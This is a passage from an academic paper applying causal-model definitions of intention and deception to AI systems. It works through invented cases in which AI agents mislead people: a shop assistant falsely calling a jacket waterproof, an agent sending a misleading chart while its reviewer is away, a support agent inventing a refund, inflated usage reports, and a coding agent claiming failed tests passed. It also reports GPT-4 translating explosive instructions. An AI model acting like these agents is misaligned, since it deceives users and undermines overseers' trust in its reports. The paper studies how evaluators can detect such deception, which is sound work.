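| $\phi$ is true | 10 | 1 | 0 | premium | buy |
| $\phi$ is false | −6 | 1 | 0 | basic | buy |

Suppose one evaluator gives the buyer's decision two values, "buy" and "don't buy". The buyer would buy a jacket whatever they knew, so their decision doesn't respond to $\phi$. By the test, they have no belief about $\phi$, and the assistant did not deceive them. Another evaluator uses three values: "premium", "basic" and "none". The buyer made the same choice they would have made if they had known $\phi$ was true, and would have switched to the basic jacket if they had known it was false. By the same test, they falsely believed $\phi$.

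The other clauses of the definition hold in both models. Recommending nothing earns the assistant 0, but if the purchase were guaranteed it would earn 1, the same as the actual policy. The assistant therefore intends the buyer's decision. Calling the jacket waterproof is the only way to make a sale, so the assistant would do it even if it could see that the jacket leaked. This means it does not believe $\phi$. The assistant deceived the buyer in the three-option model but not in the two-option model.

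No apt model can contain both decision variables. Halpern points out that adding a variable to a model commits us to being able to intervene on it, but choosing the premium jacket is a way of buying, so nobody could set one variable to "premium" and the other to "don't buy". Halpern and Hitchcock would call the three-option decision a *refinement* of the two-option one, because each value of the coarser variable corresponds to a set of values of the finer one. A refinement replaces a variable instead of adding one, so the usual stability criterion doesn't apply.

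### Are both jacket models apt?

Only the two-option model's accuracy is in doubt. The values a variable needs depend on what else is in the model. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a homeowner whose front door opens only if he gives it a solid push. A variable with two values, solid push or no solid push, is enough to predict whether the door opens. But if any push sets off his burglar alarm, and the model includes the alarm, the push variable needs three values: no push, a normal push and a solid push.

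The buyer's payoffs raise the same problem. If the evaluator entered 10 and −6 as the payoffs for "buy", the two-option model would imply that a buyer who knew the jacket leaked would leave without buying anything, when in fact they would buy the basic jacket. The evaluator can avoid this by giving the buyer a payoff of 1 for any purchase and 0 for none. The model is then accurate, because although it leaves out how much the buyer gains or loses, it correctly represents that the buyer prefers buying to not buying whatever they know about $\phi$.

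Both models meet the remaining criteria. The values of each decision variable are exclusive and exhaustive, and no variable is logically related to another in the same model. A buyer who reads a correct label and picks the cheaper jacket is a serious and normal possibility. Neither decision variable is artificial. Adding variables doesn't change either verdict on belief, because the test compares only the buyer's decisions.

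### Four ways to choose between the jacket models

**Finer values.** We could extend stability to also require that a verdict stay the same when values are split more finely. The two-option model would fail, because splitting "buy" into "premium" and "basic" changes the answer from "no" to "yes". The three-option model can fail too. Suppose the shop also sells cover for 0.5 that refunds a leaking jacket in full. The premium jacket with cover earns the buyer 9.5 if it is waterproof and −0.5 if it leaks. This averages 7.5, compared with 6.8 without cover, so the buyer takes the cover. A buyer who knew that the jacket was waterproof would not buy cover. If we split "premium" into "premium with cover" and "premium without cover", the buyer therefore no longer acts as though they knew $\phi$ to be true. By the test they do not believe $\phi$, and the verdict returns to "no".

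This pattern is general. Describing a decision more finely can reveal a difference between two actions but cannot remove one. As we refine the decision, the target can therefore stop meeting the condition "acts as though it knew $\phi$" but cannot start meeting it. It can start meeting the condition "would have acted differently had it known $\phi$ to be false" but cannot stop meeting it. The verdict on belief can therefore change from "no" to "yes" and back to "no", but cannot then return to "yes".

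People who are 80% sure of something usually do at least one thing that someone who was certain wouldn't, such as keeping the receipt. Requiring verdicts to survive every refinement is therefore too strict, because hardly anyone would count as believing anything they weren't certain of, and hardly anyone would count as deceived.

Halpern argues that a model is too coarse if it also fits another story that we would judge differently. A second buyer might like the cut of the premium jacket and get 3 from it even if it leaks. This buyer would choose the premium jacket whatever they knew. The two-option model represents both buyers identically. Yet the first would have been 7 better off knowing the truth, getting 1 from the basic jacket instead of −6, while the second would have gained nothing.

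I think this is a good reason to prefer the three-option model when the question is whether the assistant's claim led the buyer into a bad choice. It is less persuasive when the question is whether false beliefs are inflating the shop's sales, because both buyers would have bought something anyway. *Causes and Explanations*, in which Halpern and Pearl set out their definition of causation, also holds that the choice of variables depends partly on what the model is for.

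According to McDonald, a cause is *proportional* to its effect if it is sufficient for the effect and includes no unnecessary detail. Suppose a pigeon pecks at anything red and someone shows it a scarlet chip. "The chip was scarlet" is too specific as a cause of the pecking, because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red.

The assistant earns the same whichever jacket it sells, so the distinction between premium and basic isn't needed to explain its behaviour. In the three-option model, Ward and colleagues' inequality holds the buyer's decision at its actual value, "premium", so the assistant counts as intending the buyer to choose the premium jacket specifically, even though selling the basic one would have earned it just as much. The distinction is needed, however, to explain how the buyer would respond to the truth. Proportionality therefore favours two options in the clause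 about the assistant's intention and three in the clause about the buyer's belief, but the definition uses the same decision variable in both.

It is also unclear how to make proportionality into a rule. McDonald considers requiring each value of a cause to match a different value of its effect. The three-option model fails this rule because "premium" and "basic" both earn the assistant 1, but she notes that models with more than two variables could hardly ever pass it. Both models pass a weaker rule, which requires only that, for each value of the cause, switching to some other value would change the effect. She reports virtually no attempts to use proportionality as a condition on causation rather than on causal explanation.

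**Naturalness.** "Buy" may seem artificial because it lumps two different acts together, but Halpern discusses a better example of an artificial variable, taken from the philosopher Ned Hall. Alice reports Betty's party preference to a pollster, and David reports Edward's. David's report is not a cause of what the pollster records for Betty. But if the model replaces Alice's report with a variable for whether the two reports agree, Betty's recorded preference can be worked out from that variable and David's report, so David's report becomes a cause of it.

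Hall finds this result silly. Halpern replies that it would be quite reasonable if nobody had spoken to Betty and the pollster had relied on someone who knew only that she and Edward prefer the same party. A variable that looks gerrymandered in one story may describe the actual mechanism in another. In our case, the assistant's pay depends on whether there was a purchase, so "buy" is hard to dismiss as artificial.

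None of these principles excludes one jacket model without creating problems elsewhere, although the second buyer shows what the two-option model leaves out. Much of the disagreement would disappear if we specified the decision as well as the proposition when giving a verdict. The assistant deceived the buyer into choosing the premium jacket, but not into buying a jacket. The definition doesn't require specifying the decision, because it concerns only whether one agent deceived another about $\phi$. As *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) puts it, the choice of variables "essentially determines the 'language' of the discussion".

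### A chart and a table that mislead equally

The other case adapts McDonald's example of a train that can reach the station by the left or the right track. Suppose a company's sales have fallen, and an AI agent has to include one figure in a report to a manager. It can choose a chart that leaves out the worst month or a table that leaves out refunds. Either would convince the manager, who has no prior view, that sales rose. Usually a human reviewer checks the agent's figures and holds back about half of them. Today the reviewer is away, so either figure would go straight to the manager, and the agent chooses the chart.

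Let $D$ be the agent's choice and let $B$ be 1 if the manager comes to believe that sales rose. The *format model* has one further variable, $F$, for which figure reaches the manager:

$$F = D, \qquad B = 1 \text{ whether } F \text{ is the chart or the table}.$$

In this model, choosing the chart did not cause the false belief, because the manager would have believed the same thing if the agent had chosen the table, whether or not $F$ is held fixed.

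The *item model* replaces $F$ with two variables. $C$ is 1 if the chart reaches the manager, and $T$ is 1 if the table does:

$$C = 1 \text{ if } D = \text{chart}, \qquad T = 1 \text{ if } D = \text{table}, \qquad B = \max(C, T).$$

The table did not reach the manager, so the actual value of $T$ is 0. If we hold $T$ at 0 and switch the agent's choice to the table, neither figure arrives and the manager does not form the false belief. If the agent chooses the chart with $T$ still at 0, the manager does form the belief, so the choice is a cause.

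This holds under both the 2005 definition and a later, stricter one. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) gives this *modified* version, which lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. This may seem ad hoc at first, as the paper notes, but it lets us isolate one path of an effect. Suppose gender affects both a person's salary and their reliability, and both of these affect whether they repay a loan. To study the effect of gender through salary alone, we can hold reliability at its actual value. Likewise, holding the table unsent isolates the choice's effect through the chart.

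The models differ on whether the agent's choice caused the false belief, but this changes the verdict on deception only under some definitions. Under Ward and colleagues' inequality, the agent does not intend the false belief in either model. The table would have served the agent just as well with nothing guaranteed, so it had nothing to gain by choosing the chart. But an evaluator might establish the agent's aim another way, perhaps from a written plan to make the manager think that sales had risen, and use the causal model only to decide whether the agent's choice caused the belief. By Carson's definition, the choice then deceived the manager in the item model but not in the format model.

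The case also depends on the agent having no honest option. If it could have sent an accurate figure, the manager's belief would have depended on the agent's choice, which would then have been a cause in both models.

### Accuracy and background possibilities

We cannot put $F$, $C$ and $T$ in one model, because "the chart is the figure that arrives" logically implies that the chart arrives. But it may seem that one of the models must be wrong about whether the chart and the table can vary separately. If exactly one figure must arrive, $C$ and $T$ fail the independence criterion, and if both or neither could arrive, "chart" and "table" are not exclusive and exhaustive values of $F$.

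In *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*, McDonald argues that this question has no answer until we specify which possibilities we are considering. She calls this specification a *modal profile*. It lists which facts about the situation we hold fixed and which we allow to vary. In the train example, one such fact is the number of trains. A model is accurate or inaccurate only relative to a modal profile.

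Her argument applies to the equations as well as to the choice of variables. Alice, a pigeon, pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory whose paint chips are all either scarlet or cyan. She sees a scarlet chip and pecks. Suppose a model includes the equation that Alice pecks if the chip is red. Whether that equation is accurate depends on which background possibilities we allow. It is accurate if we hold fixed what the factory makes, because any red chip would then be scarlet. But if the chip could have been any colour, the equation is inaccurate, because Alice would ignore a crimson one.

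McDonald argues in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* that we can't avoid this by giving up causal models and defining causation directly in terms of what would have happened otherwise, because the truth of those counterfactuals also depends on what we hold fixed.

In our case, the *narrow background* holds fixed that the report accepts only one figure and that the reviewer is away, so exactly one of the two figures reaches the manager. The *wide background* lets both facts vary, so the manager could also receive both figures or neither. The format model is accurate relative to the narrow background and the item model relative to the wide one, even though both evaluators know the reviewer was away.

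Each model also meets the other criteria relative to its own background. The possibility that nothing arrives is serious in the wide background, since the reviewer holds back half of what the agent sends. It is also at least as normal as the actual outcome, in which an unchecked chart went straight through, so the normality order permits the contingency that the item model needs. No variable in either model looks artificial, since "the chart arrives" and "which figure arrives" are both ordinary things to record, but stability takes more work to check.

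### Attempts to exclude the format model or the item model

Stability would exclude the format model if adding a variable could change its verdict from "no" to "yes". We could add one for an earlier step, such as whether the table goes into the outgoing mail. But keeping the table out of the mail while the agent chooses it does not make the choice a cause. In the narrow background one figure must arrive, so if the table doesn't, the chart does, and the manager is still misled.

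Adding a variable for a later step is a bigger threat to the "no" verdict. Let $R$ be 1 if the manager reads the table's bottom line. Its actual value is 0, since there was no table to read. If we hold $R$ at 0 and switch the choice to the table, the manager receives the table but is not misled, so the choice becomes a cause. To keep the "no", we have to say that a manager leaving a table unread is less normal than what actually happened. That is plausible if she always reads what she receives, but the format model is stable only under this assumption.

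The item model's "yes" is more secure. Under the modified definition, the contingency holds old variables at their actual values, and by Halpern's lemma a conservative extension does not change the result of doing so. Adding variables therefore cannot turn this "yes" into a "no", provided the normality order still permits the contingency. This argument is ours, and it applies to any single event that is a cause under the modified definition. When normality plays no part, such verdicts can change only from "no" to "yes", as with verdicts on intention.

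Even in the wide background, someone could keep a single format variable by giving it four values: chart only, table only, both and neither. These are exclusive and exhaustive, and the choice of the chart is again not a cause, because choosing the table would still have misled the manager. But suppose we add a variable for whether the table passes review. Its actual value is "no", because nobody submitted the table. If we hold it there and switch the choice to the table, nothing arrives and the manager is not misled. Failing review is normal, so the choice becomes a cause, and the four-valued model is unstable. Stability therefore favours "yes" within the wide background, but it gives no reason to adopt that background.

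Proportionality instead favors replacing $C$ and $T$ with one variable for whether any misleading figure arrives, because the manager's false belief required a misleading figure but did not depend on whether it was a chart or a table. Both choices give this variable the value "yes", so choosing the chart is not a cause in this model. In the wide background, however, the model is unstable for the same reason as the four-valued one. Anyone who wants to use both principles there has to say which takes priority.

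### Can the facts settle the background?

The format model would not be apt if an apt model had to represent every serious possibility and the reviewer's holding back a figure counted as one. The usual criterion only forbids models from representing possibilities that aren't serious. McDonald considers the stronger requirement that a model represent all and only the serious possibilities, and argues that this requirement is not enough on its own.

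If every real possibility is serious, no model can satisfy the requirement. McDonald borrows an example from Hausman, Stern and Weinberger (2014), in which a cylinder of gas has a plunger that can be locked or left free. When the plunger is locked, its position determines the volume of the gas, and the volume and temperature determine the pressure. When it is free, the weight on top determines the pressure, and the pressure and temperature determine the volume, which determines the plunger's position. Unlocking the plunger changes which variables determine which others, so one set of equations cannot cover both possibilities.

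Even if we could represent everything that might have happened, almost every event would be a direct cause of almost everything that came later. Our best physics allows that a car parked near Seattle in 1932 could have travelled through a wormhole to Wuhan in 2019 and killed the first COVID-19 patient. In a model that included every such possibility, the car's staying parked would be a direct cause of the pandemic.

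We therefore have to restrict the possibilities. One way is to keep only the likely or normal ones, but how likely a possibility is depends on the class of cases we compare it with. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. For example, the chance that a given figure is held back is about one half among all of the agent's reports, but zero among reports sent on days when the reviewer is away. The report in question belongs to both classes. With more data about the reviewer, we could make these numbers more precise, but we still wouldn't know which to use.

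McDonald concludes that causation itself is relative to a set of background possibilities, but she doesn't think all sets are equally useful. In another of her examples, the Prince of Wales promises to water the Queen's plant, eats biscuits instead, and the plant wilts. Suppose the greenhouse is unlocked only while the biscuits are out, and the tearoom is too far away for him to manage both. If we hold the lock and the layout of the palace fixed, eating the biscuits is a cause of the wilting. She suggests that this sounds wrong because people prefer causal claims that hold across ordinary situations and don't rely on peculiar local facts.

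That preference gives an evaluator some reason to choose the wide background for the chart and the table, since the reviewer's absence is a peculiar local fact. Someone investigating how the manager was misled that day would have reason to hold the absence fixed. On McDonald's view, both would be describing real causal structure, and their purposes would determine only which part of it they attend to.

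## Worked cases where the alternatives, the norms or the point of view change the verdict

The verdicts in the jacket and misleading chart cases depended on how an evaluator divides an episode into variables. Evaluators who agree on every variable and equation can still disagree about deception because they compare the speaker's action with different alternatives or rank situations by different norms. They can also disagree about whether to use the speaker's model of the world or their own. We constructed a case of each kind, again with invented numbers.

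### A refund that nobody issued

A customer asks an AI support agent about a refund. The agent has the shop's records, which show no refund, but it replies that the shop has issued one. The customer believes this and closes the chat, which earns the agent 1 point. If the agent had refused to answer, the customer would have kept the chat open and the agent would have earned 0 points. If it had apologised and truthfully said there was no refund, the customer would have accepted the apology and closed the chat, and the agent would also have earned 1 point.

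Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the agent intends the false belief when some alternative would be at least as good as the lie if that belief were guaranteed, and guaranteeing anything less would not be enough.

| Alternative | Earns with nothing guaranteed | Earns with the false belief guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | 0 | 1 |
| Apologise | 1 | 1 |

If the reference set contains only the refusal, the agent intends the false belief, because refusing is worse than lying but would be just as good if the customer were going to believe in the refund anyway. By the same reasoning, the agent intends the customer to close the chat, so it deceived the customer under both the belief form and the decision form.

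Now suppose the reference set contains only the apology, which is as good as the lie even when no outcome is guaranteed. The empty set of outcomes already satisfies the inequality, so the minimality clause excludes every other set. The agent therefore intends nothing, and it did not deceive the customer under either form.

Adding variables can't settle this disagreement. It never changes a "yes" when the background stays fixed, and it can't change the "no" here because the empty set still satisfies the inequality. Both models are stable and differ only in their reference sets.

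### One alternative at a time, or all of them together

If we put both alternatives in the reference set, the verdict depends on how we read the minimality clause. Guaranteeing the false belief makes refusing as good as lying, but we also have to check that this guarantee is needed. If we check this only for the refusal, it earns 0 without the guarantee, so the agent intends the false belief. If we check it for every alternative, the apology earns 1 without the guarantee, so the agent intends nothing.

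*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) introduced the idea of a reference set. Its formula takes the best result over the whole reference set, both when it tests a set of outcomes and when it tests the smaller sets. Under this *all-alternatives reading*, the support agent intends no outcome. The paper separately defines intending an *action*, which requires only that the agent had other options and that none of them was better. The support agent meets this definition, so it lied intentionally but did not intend any result of the lie.

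Ward and colleagues are less explicit. They require an alternative policy that satisfies the inequality, and then require that no smaller set satisfy "Equation (2)", which is the same inequality. Since the alternative policy appears in the inequality, the natural interpretation is that the policy stays the same throughout. Their informal version supports this by using the same symbol for the alternative action in both conditions, as does their appendix, which restates Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition relative to a single alternative. On this *one-alternative reading*, the support agent intends the false belief.

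An agent that intends something on the all-alternatives reading also intends it on the one-alternative reading, because if no smaller set is enough for any alternative, then no smaller set is enough for the one we are testing. The refund case shows that the converse is false.

One of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples favours the one-alternative reading. Daniel, a philanthropist, gets 1 for each school or clinic he supports and pays 1 in overhead for any programme he runs. He picks a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, which is worth 8 to him. Another programme would support 2 schools and 5 clinics, worth 6, and doing nothing is worth 0. Intuitively, he intends to support both the schools and the clinics. But if the 5 schools were guaranteed, the other programme would be worth 9 and he would switch to it. The schools are therefore a minimal set by themselves, so by the definition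 Daniel does not intend to support the clinics.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this result by reducing the reference set to doing nothing, while the one-alternative reading avoids it and keeps the other programme in the set. Doing nothing is worth 5 with the schools alone, 4 with the clinics alone and 9 with both. It has to be worth at least 8, which requires both, so Daniel intends both.

A different problem with the one-alternative reading is that enlarging the reference set can only add intentions. Suppose the support agent apologises honestly and earns 1. It could instead have wiped the customer's order history, which would have brought a penalty of 1 and left the chat open. Wiping the history would be as good as apologising if we guaranteed both that the chat closed and that the history survived, but neither guarantee alone would be enough. The reading therefore implies that the agent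 apologised with the intention of keeping the order history intact, which is absurd, and it has similar implications for almost any damage the agent could have done but didn't. On the all-alternatives reading, adding the refusal to the reference set removes this result, because guaranteeing that the chat closes is then enough by itself.

### Which alternatives to include

Neither reading works well with every reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner anticipate the complaint that the choice of set could be ad hoc. They suggest including a default action, which may be doing nothing or doing what everyone expects, and sometimes also the action that society regards as moral. In one example, someone can save Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing. He saves George because saving Tom and Jim would ruin his new shoes. If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, we find that he intends to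 save George. To find that he also intends to protect his shoes, we have to include saving Tom and Jim in the reference set.

For the support agent, these suggestions lead to different alternatives. Refusing to answer is closest to doing nothing, while the apology is what a customer would expect and is also the more moral choice. Including both raises the question of how to read the minimality clause again. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intentions depend on the model in this way, and that people may disagree about which model is right.

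People may also disagree about which actions were available to the agent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss someone who acts with a gun held to his head. He intended his action if we count refusing and dying as an option, but not if we say he had no real choice. Similarly, training might leave a support agent able to write an apology but almost certain never to send one. Two evaluators could know the exact probability of an apology and still disagree about whether it was an available action.

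Much of the conflict disappears if we state the comparison. The support agent lied instead of refusing because the lie would make the customer believe in a refund and close the chat. It had no such reason to lie instead of apologising. Both statements are true. If an evaluator must answer "yes" or "no" without stating the comparison, "no" seems worse for safety purposes, because it excuses the lie on the grounds that honesty would have worked just as well.

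### An apology worth 0.95

Suppose now that the apology is longer than the other replies and incurs a penalty of 0.05 for its length, so it earns 0.95 instead of 1. With both alternatives in the reference set, neither is as good as the lie unless we guarantee something. Guaranteeing the false belief still raises what the refusal earns to 1, so the agent intends the false belief on both readings. On the all-alternatives reading, the 0.05 penalty changes the verdict from "no" to "yes", and a penalty of 0.0001 would do the same.

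If the reference set contains only the apology, the verdict depends on why the apology loses 0.05. It loses 0.05 for its length, and guaranteeing the false belief would not make it shorter, so it would still earn 0.95. In this comparison, the agent intends to keep its reply short but does not intend to mislead the customer.

Alternatively, the apology might cost nothing extra but fail to satisfy 5% of customers, who keep the chat open. Guaranteeing that those customers hold the false belief would close their chats and raise the apology's value to 1. Compared with apologising, the agent then intends the false belief only in chats with customers who would have rejected an apology. If we put the refusal back into the reference set, the verdict stays the same on the all-alternatives reading, but on the one-alternative reading the agent intends to mislead every customer.

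This is partly a question of fact. If apologies fail 5% of the time, the chance that 59 in a row succeed is just under 5%, so a modest test would probably reveal the difference. If they fail 0.1% of the time, a test of the same strength needs about 3,000 apologies. But it seems strange for a verdict about deception to depend on so small a difference. An evaluator could treat values within, say, 0.1 of each other as equal. The apology would then count as good enough again, and on the all-alternatives reading the agent would again intend nothing. But the verdict would still change suddenly, at 0.9 instead of 1, and someone would have to justify the margin. The one-alternative reading avoids this particular sensitivity, because the comparison with refusing gives "yes" whatever the apology is worth.

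### A figure inflated in 95% of reports

The next case concerns norms. An AI system writes monthly reports on how many people use a product. The system's developer has a rule that it must give the true number, but the system inflates it in 95% of reports. This month it inflates the number, and a reader believes the report. If the system had given the true number, the reader would have believed that instead.

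This is but-for dependence. Under a normality order, however, the inflation still isn't a cause if the honest alternative is less normal than what actually happened. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) explains that, in Halpern and Hitchcock's approach, one situation is more normal than another if at least one variable has a more typical value in it and no variable has a less typical one. "Typical" can refer to how often something happens or to whether it follows a rule.

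| How we rank the situations | More normal situation | Honest alternative admitted? | Is the inflation a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By frequency | inflated number | no | no |
| By the developer's rule | true number | yes | yes |

The table assumes that only the number affects the ranking, but we should also consider the reader's belief. An evaluator who ranked numbers by the rule and beliefs by frequency would find the honest situation more normal in its number and less normal in the reader's belief. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) allows such situations to be incomparable. The honest situation would then not be "at least as normal" as the actual one, so the honest alternative would again be inadmissible.

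We can avoid this by judging the belief in its context. In an example from *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), it is normal for a doctor to treat a patient if the hospital has assigned the patient to that doctor, but not otherwise. Similarly, it is normal for a reader to believe whatever number a report gives, so the belief is equally normal in both situations.

On Carson's definition, the system deceived the reader if we rank situations by the developer's rule, but not if we rank them by frequency. Ward and colleagues' inequality has no normality order, but norms can still affect the result by changing which alternatives are in the reference set. An evaluator might leave out honest reporting because the system rarely does it. If that left no alternatives in the set, the system would not count as intending anything under their definition.

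The evaluators agree about how often the system inflates the number, what the rule is and what the reader would have believed. *Graded Causation and Defaults* says that one strength of the approach is that it explains how people can agree about the causal structure of a case and still disagree about what caused what. The framework leaves open which norms *should* influence causal judgements. *Compact Representations* accepts that normality makes actual causation partly subjective, and calls the causal model the "objective core". This is little help to an evaluator who has to say whether the inflation caused the false belief, because the causal model alone doesn't settle that question.

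### Professors, assistants and pens

Psychologists have tested which norms affect people's judgements about causes. The best-known experiment is in *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (Knobe and Fraser, 2008). Participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them and professors are supposed to buy their own, but both groups usually take them. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

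Participants agreed much more strongly that the professor caused the problem than that the assistant did. Like the inflated number, the professor's action was common but against the rules. Professors and assistants both typically took pens, so frequency can't explain why participants singled out the professor.

Halpern and Hitchcock's approach gives the same answer if we rank situations by the rule. A morning on which only the assistant takes a pen is more normal than what happened, so we may use it to show that the professor was a cause. A morning on which only the professor takes one is less normal than what happened, so we may not use it to show that the assistant was a cause.

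In *Cause, ‘Cause’, and Norm*, Schwenkler and Sievers replicated the effect with a modified story in which either professors or assistants had permission. They recruited 126 people and excluded 55 who failed a comprehension check. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that Professor Smith caused the problem was 5.32 when he broke the rule and 3.70 when he didn't. This is a large effect (0.90 standard deviations), though the exclusions left a small sample.

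They also asked whether the professor *took a pen*, which readers of the modified story have to infer. Here the rule made no significant difference, with averages of 5.82 when he broke it and 5.97 when he didn't. Schwenkler and Sievers suggest that people often use the word "caused" to assign responsibility, and that norms may not affect causal judgements in general. They acknowledge that the two statements differ in other ways, in particular that only the missing pens resulted from what two people did together.

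*Two types of typicality* (Sytsma, Livengood and Rose, 2012) distinguishes what is typical of a group from what is typical of an individual. In one study, 151 people read versions of the pen story that varied how common it was for each group to take pens. This had no significant effect on their judgments about who caused the problem. The result was the same for another 183 people, who read versions that didn't mention permission.

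An individual's own habits did matter, but in the opposite direction from what a frequency ranking predicts. Among 216 people, a character who habitually took pens was more likely to be judged the cause than one who rarely did. Habit could even outweigh the rule. When the professor broke both the rule and his usual habit, while the assistant followed both, people agreed less that the professor was the cause. A study of 760 people, using 16 versions of a rewritten story, confirmed that individual habits matter and group habits don't. Sytsma and colleagues explain this in terms of responsibility, because someone who habitually does something risky makes an eventual bad outcome more likely.

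If these findings carry over from pens to AI systems, then because the system inflates the number so often, people would be more inclined to say that it caused the false belief. This counts against ranking by frequency as an account of what people ordinarily mean by "caused".

### Whose rule, and when norms should matter

Ranking by frequency is also unacceptable for evaluation, because a developer could remove evidence of deception by making the system deceive more often. If the system inflated 40% of its reports, honest reporting would be more normal and each inflation would count as a cause of false beliefs. If it inflated 95% of them, inflation would be more normal and would no longer count as a cause.

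Ranking by the developer's rule gives a better answer here, but only because the rule happens to require honesty. If the developer had told the system to inflate the number, the honest alternative would have broken the rule, and the inflation would no longer count as a cause, even though the reader would be just as misled. We could use the reader's or the public's norms instead, but then evaluators would have to agree on whose norms to use.

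Another option is to ignore normality when there is simple but-for dependence, and use it only when we have to change something else about the situation to reveal a dependence. The inflation would then be a cause however we rank the situations by normality. The bodyguard's antidote would still not be a cause on a suitable ranking, because survival depends on it only if we also imagine poison in the cup.

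Under this rule, both the professor and the assistant caused the shortage of pens, since either could have prevented it by leaving a pen on the desk. This seems acceptable if people see the two as differing mainly in responsibility. But the rule doesn't remove every disagreement about norms. If a second system would have supplied the same inflated number whenever the first reported honestly, there would be no but-for dependence, and evaluators might have to return to a normality order.

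### A message that wins approval

In the last case, the evaluators differ over whose model to use. An AI coding agent tells a user that a program passed all its tests, when two failed. The user believes this and approves the work, which earns the agent 1. An accurate report would have earned 0.1 for accuracy, but the user would not have approved the work.

Suppose the agent's model contains only its message and the user's approval, linked directly by an equation. The evaluator's model also has a variable between the two for the user's false belief.

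| What we guarantee | Accurate report earns in the agent's model | Accurate report earns in the evaluator's model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The false belief | no such variable | 1.1 |
| Approval | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The false message earns 1, so the agent intends the user's approval in both models, but it intends the false belief only in the evaluator's model. So if the agent does not share that belief, the two models agree under the decision form but disagree under the belief form.

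Ordinarily, stability would favour the evaluator's model, because adding the user's belief turns a "no" into a permanent "yes". But for Ward and colleagues, the model must represent the agent's own view of the world. If the agent has no variable for the user's belief, adding one makes the model misrepresent that view, even though it gives more information about the user.

### When the disagreement is about a fact

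The evaluators may disagree about whether the agent represents the user's belief, which is a question about the agent that its behaviour can help answer. Suppose the user reads only a faulty dashboard, which shows that every test passed. An agent that represents the user's belief and understands how the dashboard affects that belief can report accurately and still earn 1.1, so it doesn't need the false message. An agent that has learned only that one message leads to approval will keep sending that message. Ward and colleagues prove that, for an idealised agent, changes in behaviour of this kind match what the agent intends.

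They also describe a real case in which the evaluator's model may not have matched the system's. They asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it declined. Guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed its behaviour, so a simple application of their behavioural test implies that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make explosives.

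Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the prompt named it, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone to make explosives. Or it may have made the connection from the start, and naming C-4 led it to give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In that case the original result may have been intentional. The explanations differ on what GPT-4 represented when it first translated the text, so evidence about its internal workings could in principle favour one of them.

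### When no further fact would help

Suppose the evaluators agree that the coding agent has no variable for the user's belief. They could still disagree about whether that should excuse it. One might say that an agent can't intend an effect it doesn't represent. The other might say that the message worked only by misleading the user, and that a verdict about deception should reflect that.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner handle a similar conflict by separating intention from blame. They define both relative to a set of beliefs, but for blame these don't have to be the agent's own. A drunk driver may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and a doctor may not know about a dangerous side effect because he didn't read the warnings. They would judge the blame of both by what each *should* have believed. An evaluator could say that the coding agent did not intend the false belief, but is to blame for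 it because a competent agent would have foreseen it. This is more informative than a single verdict, but someone still has to decide whether "deception" requires intention or only blame.

The evaluators could also disagree about what counts as representing a belief. Suppose they find an internal state that rises both when the user thinks the tests passed and when the user is ready to approve the work. They could test it on users who think the tests passed but withhold approval because the work costs too much. The state tracks something closer to belief if it rises for these users, and something closer to approval if it doesn't.

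This test assumes that belief and approval are distinct. But as in the war game, under Ward and colleagues' behavioural test we infer the user's belief from their decision, which here is the approval. The independence criterion then excludes the evaluator's model, because it has separate variables for belief and approval. If we instead define belief by what the user would sincerely say, the two can vary separately and the model is acceptable. We could not choose between these definitions by learning more about the coding agent.

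The agent might also have many separate rules rather than a single state that corresponds to the user's belief. It could have learned, for example, that users who read only the dashboard approve anyway and that users who have seen the test log don't. With enough of these rules, it would respond to every test as though it were tracking the user's belief. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models use a causal model of their environment. Two evaluators could know every rule the agent had learned and still disagree about whether the rules together amount to a model of the user's belief.

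## Experiments that change the situation and watch the behaviour

Suppose two evaluators disagree about whether a coding agent tracks a user's belief or only the user's approval. They can change the situation, for example by introducing a faulty dashboard, and see what the agent does. Experiments like this eliminate models that predict the wrong behaviour, but they can't decide between models that predict the right behaviour in every situation, as both models of the jacket buyer do. How many models they eliminate in practice depends on how precisely the evaluators can change the situation and how consistently the system responds.

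### Intention as a change in behaviour

Ward and colleagues' inequality requires the agent's own causal model and its utilities, and an evaluator can seldom see either. Ward and colleagues therefore give another definition that uses only behaviour. It represents the agent by a *policy oracle*, $\Gamma$, which gives the policy the agent would adopt in each altered version of its environment. Let $M$ be the environment as it is, so that the agent's actual policy is $\pi = \Gamma(M)$. Let $M_{Y_{\pi|W}}$ be the same environment with the outcomes in $Y$ held, in the settings $W$, at the values $\pi$ gives them. The agent *behaviourally intends* those outcomes if

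$$\Gamma(M_{Y_{\pi|W}}) \neq \Gamma(M)$$

and no smaller $Y$ or $W$ would change its policy. Alice, who would stop watering her plants if they were certain to grow, meets this definition.

Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree under two assumptions. The agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that it maximises expected utility in every altered environment, and it must follow $\pi$ instead of an alternative only if $\pi$ is strictly better.

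To see why, suppose the agent switches to $\hat\pi$ when we hold the outcomes in $Y$ at the values $\pi$ would have given them. This doesn't change what $\pi$ earns, so an optimal agent switches only if $\hat\pi$ now earns at least as much, which is what the inequality requires. Conversely, if the inequality holds, some alternative is at least as good as $\pi$ in the altered environment. The agent then switches, either because the alternative is better or because the agent breaks ties in favour of the alternative.

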